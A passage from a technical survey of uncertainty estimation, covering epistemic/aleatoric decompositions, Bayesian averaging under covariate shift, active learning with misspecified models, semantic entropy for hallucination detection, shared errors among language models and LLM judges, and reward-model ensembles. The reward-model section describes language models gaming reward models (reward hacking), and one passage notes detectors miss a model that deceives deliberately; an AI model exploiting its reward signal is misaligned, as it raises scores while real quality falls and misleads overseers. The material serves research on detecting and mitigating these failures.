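In the noisy version, which the previous section used to test ensembles, $J$ decides whether the probability of a positive label at input 1 is 0.1 or 0.9. The mutual-information term starts at 0.368 nats, and no number of observations at input 0 changes it. It falls on average to 0.146 nats after one observation at input 1 and to 0.013 after five.

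This also matters when training inputs from a region are rare rather than absent. Suppose one training input in 10,000 is a 1 in the noiseless version. A sample of 1,000 examples has a 90% chance of containing no 1s, so the expected mutual-information term is still 0.627. Young proves that the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to the share of inputs in the region.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into noise, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only different data would remove. The usual division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can't classify the third kind consistently, because researchers commonly equate epistemic uncertainty with the mutual-information term and also define it as the part that more training data would remove. In the noiseless problem, the mutual-information term is 0.693 nats, so all of the uncertainty counts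 as epistemic. But more training data would remove none of it, so under the definition it must all be aleatoric, even though the average entropy, which is the aleatoric term, is zero.

One could object that "reducible" has only ever meant reducible by some data, and that one label at input 1 is enough. Young agrees that this removes the contradiction, but replies that reducibility then depends on which data someone can collect, and the three-way division expresses this dependence. Young also argues that common practice still follows the literal definition, regardless of what researchers would say if asked. For example, researchers validate estimates of epistemic uncertainty by showing that the estimates fall as the training set grows, and at least one popular estimator has this decline built into its formula.

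The reply is convincing about validation. A correct estimate would fail such a test at input 1, while the straight line fitted to a parabola passes it. The reply is less convincing about active learning, where the learner often chooses from a pool of unlabelled inputs. If the pool contains input 1, a learner that ranks inputs by the mutual-information term selects it immediately, since the term is zero at input 0. The difficulty remains only if nobody can label input 1.

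The entropy of 0.693 nats also depends on the prior. A learner that gave $J=1$ a prior probability of 0.99 would have a predictive entropy of only 0.056 nats at input 1. If $J$ were actually 0, its confident prediction would be wrong, and no observation at input 0 could correct it.

### What an observation is worth

Young also derives how much an extra observation $Z$ reduces the mutual-information term at a query. Let $Y$ be the outcome at the query, and let $I(A;B)$ be the mutual information of $A$ and $B$, the amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other on average. With all terms conditional on the data so far, the expected reduction is

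$$I(J;Y)-I(J;Y\mid Z)\;=\;I(J;Z)-I(J;Z\mid Y).$$

This follows from adding up the information that $Y$ and $Z$ together give about $J$, first in one order and then in the other. The last term is the information $Z$ would still give about $J$ if $Y$ were already known. Young calls it redundancy, although it is the part of the information that is irrelevant to the query. In the noisy problem, one observation at input 1 gives 0.368 nats of information about $J$, of which 0.146 are irrelevant to the query, so the mutual-information term falls by the remaining 0.222.

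If the last term is larger than the one before it, the observation raises the epistemic measure. In Young's simplest case, $J$ and $Y$ are independent fair bits, and a sensor reports whether they differ. Before the report, knowing $J$ would not help to predict $Y$, so all 0.693 nats of predictive entropy count as noise. After it, knowing $J$ would determine $Y$, so all 0.693 nats count as epistemic. The learner's prediction for $Y$ is 50–50 both times, so the report changes how the entropy is divided but not the prediction.

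Young also found that the mutual-information term increased with more data in a Gaussian process whose kernel is unknown. The variable $J$ indicates which of two candidate kernels is correct. The kernels agree on the training range, from $-3$ to 3, and differ beyond it. At $x=4$, the term rose from 0.0115 nats with two observations to 0.0145 with 32. Young concludes that data from the training range never reduce this kind of uncertainty and generally increase it.

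The increase arises because $J$ identifies the kernel but not the function. Someone who knew the kernel would still not know the function's value at 4, and this decomposition counts that ignorance as aleatoric. If $J$ instead includes everything that connects the observations to the query's outcome, the expected reduction equals $I(Y;Z)$, which is never negative. The usual posterior over parameters or functions meets this condition, so its mutual-information term can't rise on average over the model's predictive distribution, though it can rise after a surprising outcome. In the noisy problem, if the first label at input 1 is positive and the second is negative, the second label raises the term from 0.146 back to 0.368.

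### When the prior enters the average

Where data are missing, the prior can make a Bayesian model's averaged prediction less accurate than that of a single network, even though keeping the prior uncertainty there seems like good behavior. The study that ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern architectures found a large effect of this kind. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single most probable setting of the weights. But on heavily pixelated versions of the images, the Bayesian average was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the MAP estimate.

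Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, attribute the loss to weights that the training data do not constrain. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the pixels near the edges are black in every image and have the value zero. The first-layer weights attached to these pixels always multiply zero, so they do not affect the fit to the data, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise brightens the edge pixels at test time, each sampled network multiplies them by random weights and passes the result to the next layer. The MAP estimate sets these weights to zero, where the prior density is highest, so noise in the edge pixels does not affect its predictions.

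A query outside the training data can change both the average prediction and its spread, as a single ReLU unit shows. Let the model be $\max(0,\,x_1+wx_2)$ with a standard Gaussian prior on $w$, and let $x_2$ be zero in all training inputs, so the posterior on $w$ equals the prior. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, every value of $w$ predicts 1. If $x_2$ becomes 3, the posterior average rises to 1.76, with a standard deviation of 2.08, while the MAP estimate still predicts 1.

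If $x_2$ is an irrelevant pixel, the MAP prediction is exactly right and the Bayesian average is off by 0.76, though its uncertainty is larger than that error. If $x_2$ does matter and its true weight is a draw from the prior, the Bayesian average has the lower expected squared error. An ensemble of MAP estimates would then be overconfident, because $w$ is zero in every member and their predictions agree. Which method is better depends on whether the unused inputs are irrelevant, which we cannot determine from the training data.

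The same argument applies to any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, as when several pixels always add up to the same value. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The noise greatly reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but barely affected the MAP estimate. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. When convolutional networks trained on MNIST were tested on photographed house numbers, the Bayesian versions were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP estimate. On foggy or brightened digits, a Bayesian network with a heavy-tailed prior was no more accurate than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

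Deep ensembles avoid the problem mainly because weight decay pulls the unused weights to zero, as in the linear models of the previous section. Bayesian models that are linear in their weights also avoid it when the prior and noise are Gaussian, because their average prediction then equals the MAP prediction, although their variance still grows.

As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance along directions in which the training inputs vary little. This improved accuracy on many kinds of shifted data and made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles, but they still did worse than the MAP estimate on images with altered contrast. The prior works by treating these directions as irrelevant, so it also removes most of the spread along them. That is reasonable for the black pixels at the edges of a digit image, but not for a relevant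 feature that happened to be constant in the training sample.

### Choosing data by spread

If only different data can remove some of the ignorance, it makes sense to let the model decide where to look. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) chooses the input whose outcome would give the most information about the parameters:

$$x_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_x\; I(\theta;y\mid x,D).$$

BALD selects the input with the largest mutual-information term. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) describes this as equivalent to maximising expected information gain, the standard rule in Bayesian experimental design. For regression with a Gaussian posterior and Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$, the expected information gain is $\tfrac12\ln(1+v(x)/\sigma^2)$, where $v(x)$ is the posterior variance, so BALD selects the input with the largest $v(x)$.

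Even with a correct model, information about the parameters may be useless for the predictions a user needs. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) shows that BALD can select the most obscure and least relevant inputs. It proposes maximising the information a new label gives about outcomes at inputs of interest. This objective is the average over the queries of $I(Y;Z)$, the quantity to which Young's identity reduces.

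A misspecified model is a more serious problem because the rule can keep the learner from collecting evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose the learner that fits straight lines to the parabola may choose any inputs between $-1$ and 1. A line's posterior variance is always largest at one end of the interval, so the learner alternates between $-1$ and 1. The parabola equals 1 at both ends, so the fitted line approaches the constant 1.

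| | Random inputs | Inputs with the largest variance |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting prediction | 0.33 | 1 |
| Mean squared error over the interval | 0.089 | 0.533 |
| Error at $x=0$ | 0.33 | 1 |
| Posterior standard deviation at $x=0$, $n=100$ | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Mean squared residual in the training data | 0.099 | 0.010 |

Choosing inputs by variance makes the mean squared error six times as large but leaves the reported uncertainty at the centre unchanged. It also keeps the error from showing in the residuals, because the line fits the training data at the two ends to within the noise. A learner that fitted quadratic curves would also sample the centre and find the true function.

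### Measured losses and remedies

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide the error of a misspecified model into three terms. The first is the approximation error, the second is the squared distance from the fitted model to the best model in the class, and the third is an interaction, which is negative if the two deviations tend to offset each other. In the parabola example with inputs chosen by variance, the terms are 0.089, 0.444 and 0.

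The researchers ran a similar experiment with ten observations of $1+2x-0.5x^2$ and test inputs spread uniformly from $-4$ to 4. When the learner fitted quadratic curves, choosing inputs by expected information gain led to about the same error as choosing them at random. When it fitted straight lines, choosing by information gain led to higher error, and the results varied widely. Information gain still did worse than random choice when the researchers made the model more wrong by adding a cubic term to the true function. In another task, the learner located two sound sources using a model that assumed the wrong signal strengths, and its error under information gain rose slightly as it collected more data.

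Their first remedy multiplies the expected information by a factor that favours inputs which make the training sample resemble the test distribution. In the straight-line experiment, this gave lower errors than random choice or the information rule. But the user has to know the test distribution and decide how much weight to give the resemblance. With the cubic term, the remedy did worse than random choice when the resemblance had too little weight.

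A second remedy adds a preference for inputs where the fitting error would offset the approximation error. It gave the best results in the same experiment, but offsetting errors are a doubtful explanation. For straight lines, the interaction term is zero over the test distribution whichever line the learner fits, so the improvement must have come from fitting a line closer to the best one. The derivation also replaces a signed difference with its absolute value, so the rule doesn't distinguish errors that offset each other from errors that reinforce each other.

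Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, emphasise that experimental design uses the model both to choose the data and to learn from them. In one test, a learner had to find two hidden objects by measuring signal strength at places it chose. With a correct model, it measured close to both objects and found them. When some measurements were corrupted, the standard rule did not explore enough and failed to find both. The standard rule performed well when the assumed noise distribution was only slightly wrong, so misspecification does not always greatly reduce performance.

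Their alternative reduces the influence of outcomes far from the model's predictions, both when choosing data and when learning from them. In a test with five measurements of drug concentration, it did worse than the standard method when the model was correct but often did best when the model was misspecified. Using the robust method only to learn from data chosen by the standard rule was less accurate than using it for both steps, so robust inference did not fully make up for poorly chosen data. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) calls it ad hoc to simply substitute a more robust posterior, as earlier methods did. It instead treats the choice of experiment as a max–min problem, seeking the best result in the worst case.

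Weighting can also correct a biased selection. If the learner gives every input some chance of selection and weights each label by the inverse of that chance, the weighted sample represents the whole population. For the parabola, this would bring the height of the fitted line back from 1 to 0.33, though the approximation error of 0.089 would remain.

*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) used such weights to estimate population statistics from medical records of surgery patients, and a deliberately misspecified linear model to choose which records to label. At three labelling budgets, active selection gave estimates as precise as those from 85, 241 and 362 ordinary labels, compared with 76, 208 and 304 for the classical method. The misspecified model made the selection less efficient but did not invalidate the estimates, because the weighted labels corrected its errors. A population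 statistic is easier to estimate than the function's value at one input, because errors at individual inputs can average out.

Removing the bias from active selection does not always improve predictions. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) derives weights that correct the bias, and finds that the bias can harm models with few parameters, such as linear regression, but can help large neural networks by acting as a form of regularisation.

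## Shared errors in language models and reward models

Large language models are so expensive to train that users seldom have several versions of one to compare. Engineers usually ask a single model the same question many times instead. The model draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so its answers can vary between runs, but its parameters stay the same. The entropy of the answers is therefore $H(p_\theta)$ for one fixed $\theta$. The usual split counts all of this entropy as aleatoric, because the mutual-information term is zero when there is only one model.

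Engineers nevertheless read high entropy as a sign that the model has not learned the answer, and they have some reason to. A language model learns from a huge range of texts, much like the networks that Young trained across many tasks, so it may also spread its probability over several candidates when it has not learned a fact.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Entropy over exact wordings can be high just because a model phrases one answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a measure that ignores wording in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, building on an earlier version from the same research group. The user samples several answers to a question, and a language model or a smaller program groups those that mean the same thing, for example because each entails the other. The probabilities within each group add up to the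 probability of that meaning, and semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups.

A simpler variant, which *HalluScan* (2026) describes, needs only the answers and uses each group's share of them as its probability. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia ten times. If nine answers mean Canberra and one means Sydney, the semantic entropy is

$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.325\text{ nats}.$$

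If all ten answers mean Sydney, it is 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

The method targets confabulations, which are wrong answers that change when the user repeats the question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the same Oxford group, OATML, reports that semantic entropy predicted errors better than all the baselines across several datasets and models, including GPT-4. About five samples are enough, and the procedure needs roughly ten times the computation of a single answer. The grouping sometimes fails. In one case, the program separated answers that gave a full date from those that gave only the year, which made a consistent model look uncertain.

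### When low entropy is good evidence

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why the method works on ordinary quiz questions. They define epistemic uncertainty as $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$, where $p^*$ is the true distribution over answers and $p$ is the model's. If a question has exactly one right answer, this equals $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$.

High entropy then guarantees a large error. If no answer has a probability above 0.5, the right one doesn't either, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.693 nats. A model can still be wrong on a single question when its entropy is low, but a model with a low average loss can't be confidently wrong very often. When the entropy is 0.325 nats or less, one answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.1, so the loss is at least 2.3 nats.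 Suppose a model's average loss is 0.2 nats and its entropy is this low on half the questions. It can be wrong on at most 17% of those questions, because a larger share would raise the average loss above 0.2 nats.

This bound depends on the model's accuracy as well as its entropy. On questions where the average loss is 2 nats, the same calculation gives no useful limit. A user therefore needs to know how well the model does on similar questions before relying on low entropy.

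Tomov and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They measured concordance, the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with single answers, semantic entropy's concordance ranged from 0.73 to 0.91. It was lower for the instruction-tuned version than for the base version of Gemma (0.76 compared with 0.91) and Qwen (0.73 compared with 0.87), but slightly higher for Llama. The newest of these models dates from early 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

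### Wrong answers that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that a model makes every time. They first recorded a model's answer when it always picked the most probable next word. If that answer was wrong, they drew 15 random samples and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first answer.

Across nine Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The errors of larger models are therefore harder to catch by sampling. If a small model makes 30 varying and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a larger one makes 10 of each, the self-consistent share grows from a quarter to a half.

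Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors on four models and two question sets. The table gives the range of AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
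| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's activations added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition. If all the samples share one meaning, their entropy is zero and no correct answer can score lower, so the AUROC on those samples cannot exceed 0.5. The few slightly higher values suggest that the detector used fresh samples. The other rows are more informative because the definition of repeated errors doesn't force those detectors to do worse. The trained classifiers still separated many repeated errors from correct answers, but they needed labelled examples.

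Farquhar, one of the researchers behind the method, had already noted this limit in a University of Oxford press release (2024), saying that the method would not catch consistent mistakes. OATML lists three cases that it misses: a model that has learned false facts or a faulty style of reasoning, one whose training does not apply to a new setting, and one that deceives deliberately.

Adapting the score to individual claims in a longer text can cause it to miss other errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares a claim with 25 other samples from the same model, classifies each sample as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither, and takes the entropy over those three groups. The entropy is zero whether all 25 samples support the claim or all 25 contradict it, so a user would have to check which group the samples fell into.

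### Questions with several answers

Some questions have more than one right answer, so a model can give varied answers without being wrong. Tomov and colleagues took two existing sets of such questions, MAQA and AmbigQA, and added an estimate of each answer's true probability, based on how often the answer appears with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the estimates are 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen.

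| Concordance with epistemic uncertainty | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual-information term across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the most ambiguous questions, low entropy even tended to accompany high epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of the model's answer probabilities can determine epistemic uncertainty in general. For any prediction $p$, the true distribution might equal $p$, which makes the epistemic uncertainty zero, or might put all its probability on the answer that is least likely under $p$. Telling these cases apart requires further evidence, such as two independently drawn answers to the same question.

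But the near-random figures exaggerate the problem for someone who only wants a correct answer. A model that answers "heat" 90% of the time, and "fuel" or "oxygen" 5% each, always names a correct part of the fire triangle. Its epistemic uncertainty under this definition is still 0.89 nats, because its probabilities differ from the Wikipedia frequencies. Those frequencies are also a doubtful standard of truth, although Tomov and colleagues found similar ones in a different collection of texts.

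*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) looks at correctness instead and finds a milder version of the same problem. When a question has several right answers, correct responses get higher uncertainty scores, which overlap more with the scores of incorrect responses. When a question is underspecified, such as "Who won the championship?" without a sport, the model often picks one interpretation and answers consistently, so its uncertainty score is lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. For some models, asking the model to state its confidence in words revealed this kind of ambiguity better.

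Two other papers try to measure the ambiguity separately. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) samples possible readings of the question rather than answers, because answers also reflect what the model knows, and reports that this detects ambiguity better with less computation. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives an error predictor information about ambiguity alongside the uncertainty score. The predictor improved for every model and dataset tested, but some versions of the method need training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

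### Agreement between different models

A second language model can reveal an error that the first one repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. *Uncovering Confident Failures* uses this by comparing the similarity of answers between models with their similarity within each model. Ten identical answers from one model still get a high uncertainty score if other models answer differently.

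Other studies found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

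These results are consistent with the 9.6%, because that figure includes questions that Llama answered correctly. If Llama was wrong on 20 of every 100 questions in the group and repeated Qwen's error on 9.6 of those 20, the models would agree about 48% of the time when both were wrong.

Random choice is also a weak baseline. Multiple-choice questions often have one wrong option that is more plausible than the others, and two unrelated models may both choose it. If three quarters of all wrong answers went to the same option and the rest were split evenly between the other two, independent models would agree 59% of the time when both were wrong. The high agreement on HELM therefore does not prove that the models have a common flaw in their training. Agreement on a wrong answer is just as misleading to a user whatever its cause.

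Tempting wrong answers cannot fully explain why some pairs of models make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Kim and colleagues also found that, on HELM, pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 14 percentage points more often, while having the same developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points and a shared developer added 7.

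Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy in a different way. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so they subtracted the agreement expected from independent models:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each samples one from its own probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what this probability would be if each model always gave the right option its average probability and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. With four options and an average probability of 0.8 on the right option for each model, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.64+0.04/3=0.653$. An observed agreement of 0.75 then gives $\kappa=0.28$, where 0 means no more agreement than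 chance and 1 means complete agreement.

They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, $\kappa$ rose strongly with accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Mistakes in the answer key could contribute, since accurate models would then agree on correct answers that the benchmark marks wrong. The assumption that errors spread evenly over the wrong options also has the same weakness as Kim and colleagues' baseline.

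Stronger models make fewer errors, so their agreement is not necessarily weaker evidence when their errors are more correlated. The invented figures below show the two effects together.

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each model gets wrong | 40% | 10% |
| Questions both get wrong | 25% | 6% |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 50% | 70% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 22% | 5% |
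| Share of one model's errors that the other repeats | 31% | 42% |

An answer is more likely to be right when stronger models agree on it than when weaker models do, so agreement between stronger models is more useful for choosing which answers to accept. But stronger models also agree on a larger share of their remaining errors, so checking where they disagree finds a smaller share of those errors.

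Shared errors also distort evaluation when one language model grades another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge answers without a reference solution. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). Across all judges, scores rose with similarity to the judge, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer.

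### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Developers also use ensembles during training. To make a language model more helpful, they often train a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies to give better replies higher scores. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. This favours replies that the reward model overrates, and the replies become less like the ones people compared. As a result, the score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

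In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models and penalised replies that the models scored differently. One method subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of the five scores from their mean, and another uses the lowest score. In the invented example below, $\lambda=0.5$. Reply A is good, reply B exploits an error in one reward model, and reply C exploits an error that all five share.

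| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.0, 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| C | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Both penalties put A ahead of B, which averaging alone does not, but neither affects C.

The experiments used a larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judgement. When the language model produced up to 12,500 replies and kept the one with the highest score, ensembles improved quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With a quarter of the preference labels deliberately wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%. Averaging without a penalty still led to overoptimisation in the noisy case, but the two penalised scores did not.

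Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The penalties reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small additional penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, that additional penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

All five reward models started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same data, so they differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much this limits an ensemble. They pretrained five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two models with different pretraining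 disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate each other's choices.

On a summarisation task, reward models chose the best of many sampled summaries. The chosen summary beat one from the original language model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Subtracting the standard deviation of an ensemble's scores from their mean usually made little difference compared with using the mean alone, so most of the gain in these experiments came from averaging out individual models' errors rather than from penalising disagreement.

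Even the ensemble members that were pretrained separately shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the replies were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long in one task, and in another, where the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The members consistently scored these changes as improvements. Length is easy to learn, and networks tend to share a bias toward such features. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the replies into regions where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

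The amount of reward hacking detected also depended on the evaluator. A large reward model trained on the same preference data detected less of it than PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data. The same concern applies to Coste and colleagues, who replaced human judgement with a reward model that also produced their training labels. This may be one reason their conclusions were more optimistic than those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences.

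Later work has mainly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two kinds of ensemble. In the first, the members share one network but have separate output layers. In the second, each member trains a small set of additional weights, which was more effective against reward hacking. The members of both kinds still share the pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues identified as a limit. Another approach averages the parameters of several reward models into one model, which can improve scores on unfamiliar replies but leaves no disagreement to measure.

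*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it unless they have additional information about unfamiliar replies. Disagreement among an ensemble's members has not proved a reliable guide to collecting that information either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports that in 2022 Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which replies people should compare next, and that this worked no better than choosing at random. They suspected that their reward models were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model.

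## Testing and correcting uncertainty estimates

A user can compare the reported spread with actual errors on data held out from training. The comparison is indirect because the user observes outcomes, not the true function. On average, a squared residual equals the noise variance plus the squared error of the prediction $m(x)$, so the user has to subtract the noise variance to estimate the squared error.

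### Comparing spread with held-out errors

One test sorts held-out inputs into bins by their reported variance and compares the average variance in each bin with the average squared error. The table shows the results for the straight line fitted to 100 observations of the parabola. The posterior variance grows with distance from the centre, so inputs with similar variance lie at similar distances from it.

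| Distance from the centre | Posterior variance | Mean squared residual | Same, minus the noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 0.00011 | 0.108 | 0.098 |
| 0.25–0.5 | 0.00014 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| 0.5–0.75 | 0.00022 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| 0.75–1 | 0.00033 | 0.217 | 0.207 |

The reported variance is between 55 and about 900 times too small, and the bin with the smallest error has the second-largest variance.

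Rank correlation is a weaker test because it only measures whether inputs with more spread have larger errors. An ensemble whose spread is a hundred times too small everywhere can still get a perfect score. For the straight line, the rank correlation between posterior variance and absolute error is 0.10 over the whole interval. It is −1 for inputs within 0.58 of the centre and 1 for those farther out, so a good result on one set of test inputs may not hold for another.

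Noise can also make a correct posterior spread look useless. A learner that fits quadratic curves to the same data has an accurate posterior variance, but the noise variance is on average 33 times as large as the posterior variance. The ranking of single residuals is therefore almost random, and the residuals would correlate very little with the spread.

A third test measures coverage separately in different regions. If the straight-line learner also estimates its noise level, it treats the misfit as noise and estimates a standard deviation of 0.31. Its 95% intervals then contain 96% of new outcomes overall but only about 65% of those with inputs more than 0.9 from the centre. A tester would find this only by thinking to check the ends of the input range separately, which is easy with one input but hard with a thousand pixels.

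Researchers often evaluate spread by how well it detects unusual inputs. They calculate how often an input from another source has a larger spread than a familiar one. The three learners that predicted the parabola's value at 6 would all get a perfect score on that input, because each has a larger standard deviation there than anywhere between −1 and 1. Yet their typical errors at 6 ranged from one standard deviation for the quadratic learner to about 360 for the straight-line learner.

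An unfamiliar input may also be easy to predict. Hoarau mapped the reported uncertainty and the error of a method that measures distance from the centre of each class. On a problem with two overlapping classes, uncertainty was high in all four corners of the map, but error was not. Conversely, the deep ensemble missed the oscillations of the synthetic sine function within the range of its training data, a region that a detection test would not cover.

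### What epistemic calibration checks

Hoarau's 2026 preprint turns the strict form of calibration described earlier into a test designed for spread, under the name epistemic calibration. In a group of inputs with the same distribution of predictions, let $\bar p$ be the mean of that distribution, $v$ its variance, and $r$ the frequency of positive outcomes. Calibration requires $r=\bar p$ in every group. Expanding the square gives

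$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(r-p_\theta)^2\big]=(r-\bar p)^2+v ,$$

so the test can instead compare the expected squared distance on the left with the reported variance $v$.

The error measure averages the absolute difference between these two quantities over the groups. Few inputs have exactly the same set of predictions, so Hoarau uses a clustering algorithm to group similar sets into bins. Hoarau proves that the estimate converges to the true value as the numbers of test inputs, models and bins grow. In a simulation with 10,000 test inputs, about 200 bins worked best.

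The test uses the spread of the predictions to form the groups, but it doesn't check whether the spread is the right size. In the formula, the variance appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, which leaves $(r-\bar p)^2$. Suppose two models predict 0.4 and 0.6 for every input in a group, and half the outcomes are positive. The variance is 0.01, which equals the expected squared distance from 0.5, so the predictor passes. If the models instead predict 0.1 and 0.9, both numbers are 0.16, and the predictor passes again.

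Hoarau's main theorem is that in an epistemically calibrated predictor, the spread carries no information about the label beyond what the mean already gives. This provides a simple check. If images with a mean prediction of 0.9 turn out positive 95% of the time when the spread is low and 80% of the time when it is high, the predictor isn't epistemically calibrated. The spread is useful in that case because an engineer could use it to correct the mean to 0.95 or 0.8, after which it would carry no further information about the label.

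Hoarau presents the theorem as complementary to the argument by Jiménez and colleagues that epistemic estimates are fundamentally incomplete because they omit bias. Hoarau agrees that a calibrated model's spread cannot encode bias, but argues that users can still trust such a model locally. The two claims concern different errors. Jiménez and colleagues measure how far the prediction is from the true probability at each input, while Hoarau averages the true probabilities over all inputs with the same predictions. Hoarau's reply therefore does not answer their objection where errors cancel within a group. For example, the classifier that could not use feature B has zero spread and passes the test perfectly, although every prediction in its evenly split group is off by 0.5.

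In the benchmark, Hoarau divided CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "truck or not", and compressed the images before giving them to the models. The error was at most 0.01 for deep ensembles, dropout and two other neural-network methods, and 0.03 to 0.04 for random forests, which average many decision trees. Bayesian logistic regression had the second-worst average error among the methods the test is meant for. Its error was 0.00 on nine tasks and 0.24 on trucks, which looks more like one failed fit than a result of the model's linear decision boundaries, as Hoarau suggests.

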